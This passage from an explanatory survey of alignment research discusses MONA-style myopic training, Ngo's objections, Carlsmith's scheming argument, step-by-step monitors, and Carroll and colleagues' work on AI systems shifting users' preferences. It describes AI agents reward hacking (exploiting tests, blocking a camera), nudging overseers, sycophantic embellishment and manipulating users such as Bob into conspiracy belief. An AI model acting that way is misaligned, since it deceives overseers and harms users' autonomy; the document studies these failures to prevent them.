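| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Steps that the forecaster expects to pay off, including exploits it doesn't report |
| Finishes the task themselves and scores the result | Steps that nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the AI finish in a simulator and scores the result | Any exploit that works in the simulator |
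| Lets the AI finish in the real world and scores the result | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

The team expects the second method to be the right choice in many cases. The ranking is based mostly on argument, since nobody has yet compared all six methods in a realistic task.

Much of the current work on training language-model agents relies on results. According to *TRCA* (2026), automatic methods for scoring intermediate steps often try out many continuations from each step, while other methods work backwards from completed attempts. These scores indicate which steps mattered, but a developer who trained on them myopically would lose most of MONA's protection. Human scores for each step aren't sufficient either if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The ordinary agents in the coding and loan tasks received a score for each step and still learned the exploits.

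### Ngo's argument against myopic training

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training gives up a lot of performance for no clear gain in safety. Part of the argument is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and s′ the next state. An ordinary, far-sighted agent will behave exactly like a myopic agent trained on M if its reward is

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

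Suppose the approval of an action is 5, the best approval available in the next state is 6, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Subtracting the discounted next approval from the current one gives a reward of 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4. A far-sighted agent maximizing this reward values the action at −0.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5, which equals its approval. Myopia alone therefore rules out no behaviour, and an agent may have to plan far ahead to work out which action an accurate overseer would approve.

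A theorem in *MONA* supports this point, although the team present it as a favorable result about performance. If the approval of each action equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect afterwards, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the measured reward. So in Camera Dropbox, an overseer that perfectly forecast the measured reward would teach the agent to block the camera. MONA avoided the exploit there because the researchers based approval on the intended reward.

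Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence no longer holds when an agent can influence its feedback, because a far-sighted agent, unlike a myopic one, has a reason to take actions that raise its later ratings. Ngo doubted that this would matter much for tampering with training code, since an agent would be unlikely to discover how to do it by accident. An agent that tampered would already have intended to, and the important problem would be how it came to have that intention.

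Manipulating people is easier to learn gradually. Ngo found the case for myopia somewhat persuasive here, but thought that a useful myopic agent would have the same problem. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed prediction would contain the propaganda, which might influence the overseer. A rough prediction would be safer, but Ngo expected it to be too rough to teach the agent difficult work. An overseer training an agent to build a rocket, for instance, would have to know months ahead which bolts it will need.

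This dilemma is less severe when the overseer can judge a step without predicting everything that follows. In the coding task, the grader checked only whether the tests were correct, and the MONA agent still became a better programmer. But that task had only two steps, and the second earned its own reward. A months-long project with no reward until the end would be closer to Ngo's rocket.

Defenders of myopic training also argue that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in a reward function. An agent that earns a point for every berry it collects has a reason to seize the whole forest. Under approval training, an overseer who wants berries would have to approve each step of the seizure. Ngo replied that an overseer who noticed the seizure could penalize it under ordinary training too. The two sides therefore disagree most about what happens when the overseer doesn't notice. The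 coding and loan experiments tested this case, and MONA did better in both with the same feedback.

Those experiments don't settle what a more capable agent would be trying to do. Ngo distinguished myopic training from myopic thinking and saw little reason to expect one to produce the other. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that training an AI to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond its training episodes, even if the episodes are short but aim to produce long-term planning. MONA's approval rewards steps for their long-term usefulness, so it may carry this risk. An agent with such a goal could choose a step that commits its later selves to pursuing it, even though training gave it no reason to.

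### The loss of performance

Ngo's objection about performance is harder to answer. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary overseer can wait for the reply before giving a reward, while MONA's overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

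The agent can still become better than its overseer. The DeepMind team proves that if the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would collect after it, a MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. Suppose an expert's usual drive to work takes 40 minutes, and turning left first and then driving as usual would take 35. An agent that imitates the expert takes 40 minutes, but a MONA agent turns left. The guarantee covers only the measured reward, and it requires the overseer to forecast the expert's later reward accurately.

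In 2025, the team advised against using MONA for current systems because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They recommended it for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusted the monitor to catch them.

MONA also assumes that people can judge one step more reliably than a long sequence. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It tested AI monitors that looked for errors in written reasoning. Monitors that judged one step at a time, without seeing the conclusion, had a balanced accuracy of 0.614 (guessing scores 0.5) and missed 42% of the errors. Monitors that read all of the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.637 and missed 38%.

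The difference is small, and the two conditions differed in several ways, including how many decisions each monitor had to make. Finding a mistake in an argument is also a different task from predicting whether an action will be useful. But the weaker monitors raised many false alarms when they judged step by step, and MONA is intended for overseers weaker than the agent they supervise.

### Persuasion within one step

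MONA does not stop an agent from influencing its feedback within a single step. The assistant that embellished its plan did so in one message, so MONA would also train it to embellish if the overseer responded as that user did. Ordinary RLHF on single replies can produce sycophancy even though it is close to MONA, in that each reply's reward depends only on its own rating.

Overseers can reduce the problem by making steps small enough to judge accurately. They can also ask the agent to explain why a step is a good idea, which helps them forecast better. But the DeepMind team warn that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can also use the explanation to win approval.

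A different remedy, proposed by Liang and colleagues in 2025, conflicts directly with MONA. It aims to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what would happen if they followed the AI's advice. A user who sees an embellished plan fail is less likely to reward the embellishment. But the rating then depends on outcomes, and a system that can take several steps could again earn approval by making those outcomes look good. The DeepMind team prefer to keep approval as a forecast and look for other ways to prevent persuasion within a step, such as giving the overseer better tools for checking what the agent has written.

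## When the person's preferences change

A forecast of an action's results can disagree with a judgement made afterwards because the forecast was wrong or because the person now wants something different. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

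An evidence agent assumes that a single fixed θ explains everything Alice says, so it has to treat one of her two conflicting requests as a mistake. But she may have meant both. If she has changed her mind, better inference won't determine whether the assistant should follow her earlier or her later preferences.

The assistant may also have caused the change. An assistant that maximizes Alice's future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up content and sincerely says so, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start. The embellished plan was no more useful for having a better description, but here the assistant changes the intended reward along with the feedback.

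### Rewards that can move

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It has states and actions like an ordinary decision problem, but the person's θ can change at every step. The transition rule gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, even one the person takes while holding a different θ. In this model, θ covers everything in a person that affects their judgement, including moods and beliefs, because current methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate these from preferences.

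A policy is optimal under a given θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every θ the person could come to have.

Treating θ as part of the state of the world doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer still has to decide which θ to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designer has decided, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary one with a fixed reward.

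### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a believer for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| By his altered preferences | −100 | 100 |

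Before Bob becomes a believer, he never wants to see this material, even if he later comes to believe it, but once he is a believer, he always wants to see it, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximizes *real-time reward*, which scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over a long period do roughly this. If Bob starts with his original views, doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100H − 200.

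| Steps | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the system turns Bob into a believer. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for deterministic problems in which the agent can change a person's reward function once, irreversibly. If the agent can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than without it, an agent with a long enough horizon will make the change, however much reward it loses at first.

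The conclusion that Bob is better off as a contented believer assumes that a score of 100 from the believer means as much as a score of 100 from the original Bob. Suppose the original Bob knew how the system worked and tried to protect himself over ten steps by reporting a larger loss from the first exposure. He would have to report a loss of more than 800. The believer could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

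A system that maximizes real-time reward can influence a person who prefers, both before and after the influence, that it do nothing. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score them at 25 and 20, so they still prefer doing nothing by 5 points. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the system influences them.

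The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* makes a similar objection with an imaginary pill. The pill would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but give them more lifetime well-being, even if well-being is measured by how far their desires are satisfied. The post argues that taking the pill could still be worse for someone who would rather honour their current attachments. People can be wrong about what is good for them, but higher satisfaction after the pill doesn't show that this person was wrong.

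### Keeping to the initial preferences

A designer could instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences, so that changing his mind no longer raises the score. Under those preferences, doing nothing earns 10 a step and showing him conspiracy theories loses 100, so the system leaves him alone.

When Bob starts as a believer, the best policy shows him conspiracy theories forever. If he happened to return to his original views, it would lead him back to the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Collecting fresh feedback from time to time may not solve this problem, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will ask for more.

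*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. A system committed to a person's initial preferences would have no reason to start such a conversation.

The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, also model a milder kind of lock-in. Each person has an assistant with an estimate M of that person's values V. The person's values move towards E, the values that best suit present social conditions, but the assistant pulls them back towards its estimate:

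$$V_{t+1} = V_t + w(E_t - V_t) + \alpha(M_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t)$$

Here w is how fast the person adapts, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. The full model adds random exploration and the influence of neighbours. Without them, if E moves at a constant speed v, these rules imply that the person eventually trails behind it by

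$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the person lags five times as far behind as they would without the assistant. If the assistant updates eight times as fast, this falls to 1.5 times. The person may not notice, because in this model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

This is a simulation, not evidence about real users. It also assumes that each moment has a set of values that suits it best, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting what society rewards is sometimes morally necessary.

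Scoring by initial preferences can also lead an assistant to change the person this scoring was meant to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. With an AI assistant's encouragement, he becomes one and finds he hates it, rating it −10 per step. An assistant that scores every step by his original ambition will keep encouraging him anyway.

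Derek's later preferences don't affect the assistant's score, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on them, but it changes them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as influence too. In their terms, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the assistant did nothing.

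The TI-ignoring agent, which evaluates future outcomes using the current reward function and replans at each step, does somewhat better. It would encourage Derek to become a poet but stop encouraging him once he disliked it.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose preferences score each step. The table shows what an optimal system does under each objective if Bob starts with his original views and Derek starts with his ambition.

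| Objective | What scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | Influences him | Does nothing |
| Final reward | Their preferences at the end | Influences him | Encourages him |
| Initial reward | Their preferences at the start | Does nothing | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | The preferences they would have had at that step without the agent | Does nothing | Encourages him |
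| Constrained real-time reward | Their preferences at that step, but the agent may not alter how those develop | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | Their present preferences, for one step only | Does nothing | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences they could reach, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |

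The final-reward objective leaves the agent freest to influence the person. Even with a single step, influencing Bob scores 100 by the preferences of the believer he becomes, while doing nothing scores 10. RLHF resembles this objective because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them.

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, and they do so by ruling out most influence of any kind, which is a problem for an assistant that is supposed to change people by teaching or counseling them.

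A myopic system, which maximizes only immediate reward, leaves Bob alone because his first exposure earns −100. But a shorter horizon isn't always safer. Clickbait earns a recommender more than ordinary news on the first step, then leaves the user disillusioned and lowers later rewards. A myopic system therefore chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Planning further ahead may also let the system discover how to make its users addicted.

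It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A video site might choose recommendations one at a time by predicting how long each would keep the user watching in that session. If the site keeps retraining its predictor on the results of its latest recommendations, and the predictions are accurate, the system converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

### What the person would have wanted anyway

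The natural-shifts objective applies the idea behind counterfactual feedback to the preferences themselves. It scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the agent had done nothing:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{no action})\; R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This reduces the lock-in. Suppose Bob starts as a believer but would gradually lose interest if the system left him alone, and let p be the probability that he would have returned to his original views by a given step. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores −100p + 100(1 − p), and doing nothing scores 10p − 100(1 − p). Doing nothing scores higher once p exceeds 200/310, or about 65%, so the system then stops showing him conspiracy theories, whether or not he still believes them.

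Derek gets no such protection, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. This objective also keeps an assistant from helping people improve on what they would have become alone. If someone would never have questioned a harmful belief, the assistant treats that belief as settled.

Constrained real-time reward allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop as they would have without the agent. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this constraint is to do nothing.

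Both objectives require a clear definition of "doing nothing." A recommender has to show its users something, so Carroll and colleagues chose ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Changes the person endorses

People welcome some changes to their preferences, so a designer could allow only those. Carroll and colleagues trace two versions of this test to the debate about *nudging*, in which institutions steer people towards particular choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that an illegitimate nudge might produce this judgement by changing the person's preferences, and suggested that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Bob's exposure to conspiracy theories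 passes the first test because he is glad of it once he believes them, but it fails Pettigrew's because he would not have approved beforehand.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, extends Pettigrew's test to whole policies. A policy qualifies if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could reach. The agent then picks a qualifying policy for which no other qualifying policy is better by some of those preferences and at least as good by the rest. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Staying undecided is the worst outcome both by Taylor's current preferences and by those Taylor would have as a cook or a teacher, so the assistant encourages one career or the other.

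Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that because doing nothing always qualifies, ParetoUD would often recommend it in practice. Carroll and colleagues concede that their objective is very conservative, but it doesn't always recommend doing nothing, as Taylor's case shows. A more specific problem is that ParetoUD can reject a policy because of preferences that only manipulation could produce. If an assistant could turn Bob into a believer, the scores he would give as a believer count against any policy he would then dislike, even if the assistant never changes his beliefs. Helping Bob check a source might fail the test for that reason.

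Kanwal and Tran argue that systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, because people form them partly through interaction, and that designers should therefore regulate this influence. In their sketch, the system maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being within several limits on how it may change them. One limit, *inner coherence*, caps the conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another, *reflective endorsement*, caps how dissatisfied the person is when they look back on the whole course of events.

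The conspiracy example passes the limit on looking back, because by the end Bob is a believer who scores every exposure at 100, and no other course of events would have pleased him more. The separate limit on manipulation would have to rule the example out, and applying that limit requires somebody to say which influences are manipulative.

Other researchers try to answer that by looking at how a change came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control to language models in real conversations, excludes "genuine moral learning" from its definition of distorted values. A user counts as learning if they reflect on the AI's perspective, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that the new view is authentically theirs. Bob the believer could easily report that feeling, so the requirement to reflect matters more. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that a system should follow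 changes that reflect well-formed preferences, and may have reason to ignore those that arise when people stop weighing all the information in front of them. Both kinds of change can produce the same feedback, so the system would need other evidence of the cause.

Asking people again later would help if an AI's influence wore off quickly, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking with language models shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns only temporarily. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots steered some participants towards stricter moral judgements and others towards more lenient ones, and the changes persisted for 14 days. Asking those participants about their values two weeks later would therefore have produced answers still influenced by the chatbots.

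### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any formula will settle these cases. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

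Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. Others would say the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left in peace when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues don't claim to know who is right.

Pettigrew's own theory of personal choice, from 2019, takes a weighted average of the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves. With these numbers, influencing the person scores higher unless the original preferences get more than about 65% of the weight. Protecting Bob while nudging Diana therefore requires a weight above that threshold for him and below it for her, and nothing in the model justifies the difference. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights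 could lead to inconsistent plans.

Parfit raised the underlying difficulty in 1982. People might hope to judge their life as a whole, from no particular time, but they make every judgement at some moment within it. Parfit's "present-aim theory", the view that people should act on their current aims, roughly corresponds to scoring by initial preferences and replanning. L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard go further, arguing that people have no rational basis for decisions that change who they are.

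Carroll and colleagues conclude that AI assistants might make acceptable trade-offs without an optimal rule. Friends and teachers help people through changes of mind in ways that most of us accept, without a theory of which self should count, and societies hold elections although no voting rule satisfies every reasonable requirement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, questions the assumption that a reward function represents what people want well enough to be the target at all.

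Designers could also let people state preferences about influence itself, which the model can express only indirectly. Bob could then say that he doesn't want a recommender to change his beliefs, whatever he comes to think later. This would help while he still held that view, but Alice had already given her assistant a similar instruction, to refuse her future requests, and she withdrew it in her later message when she gave up the diet.
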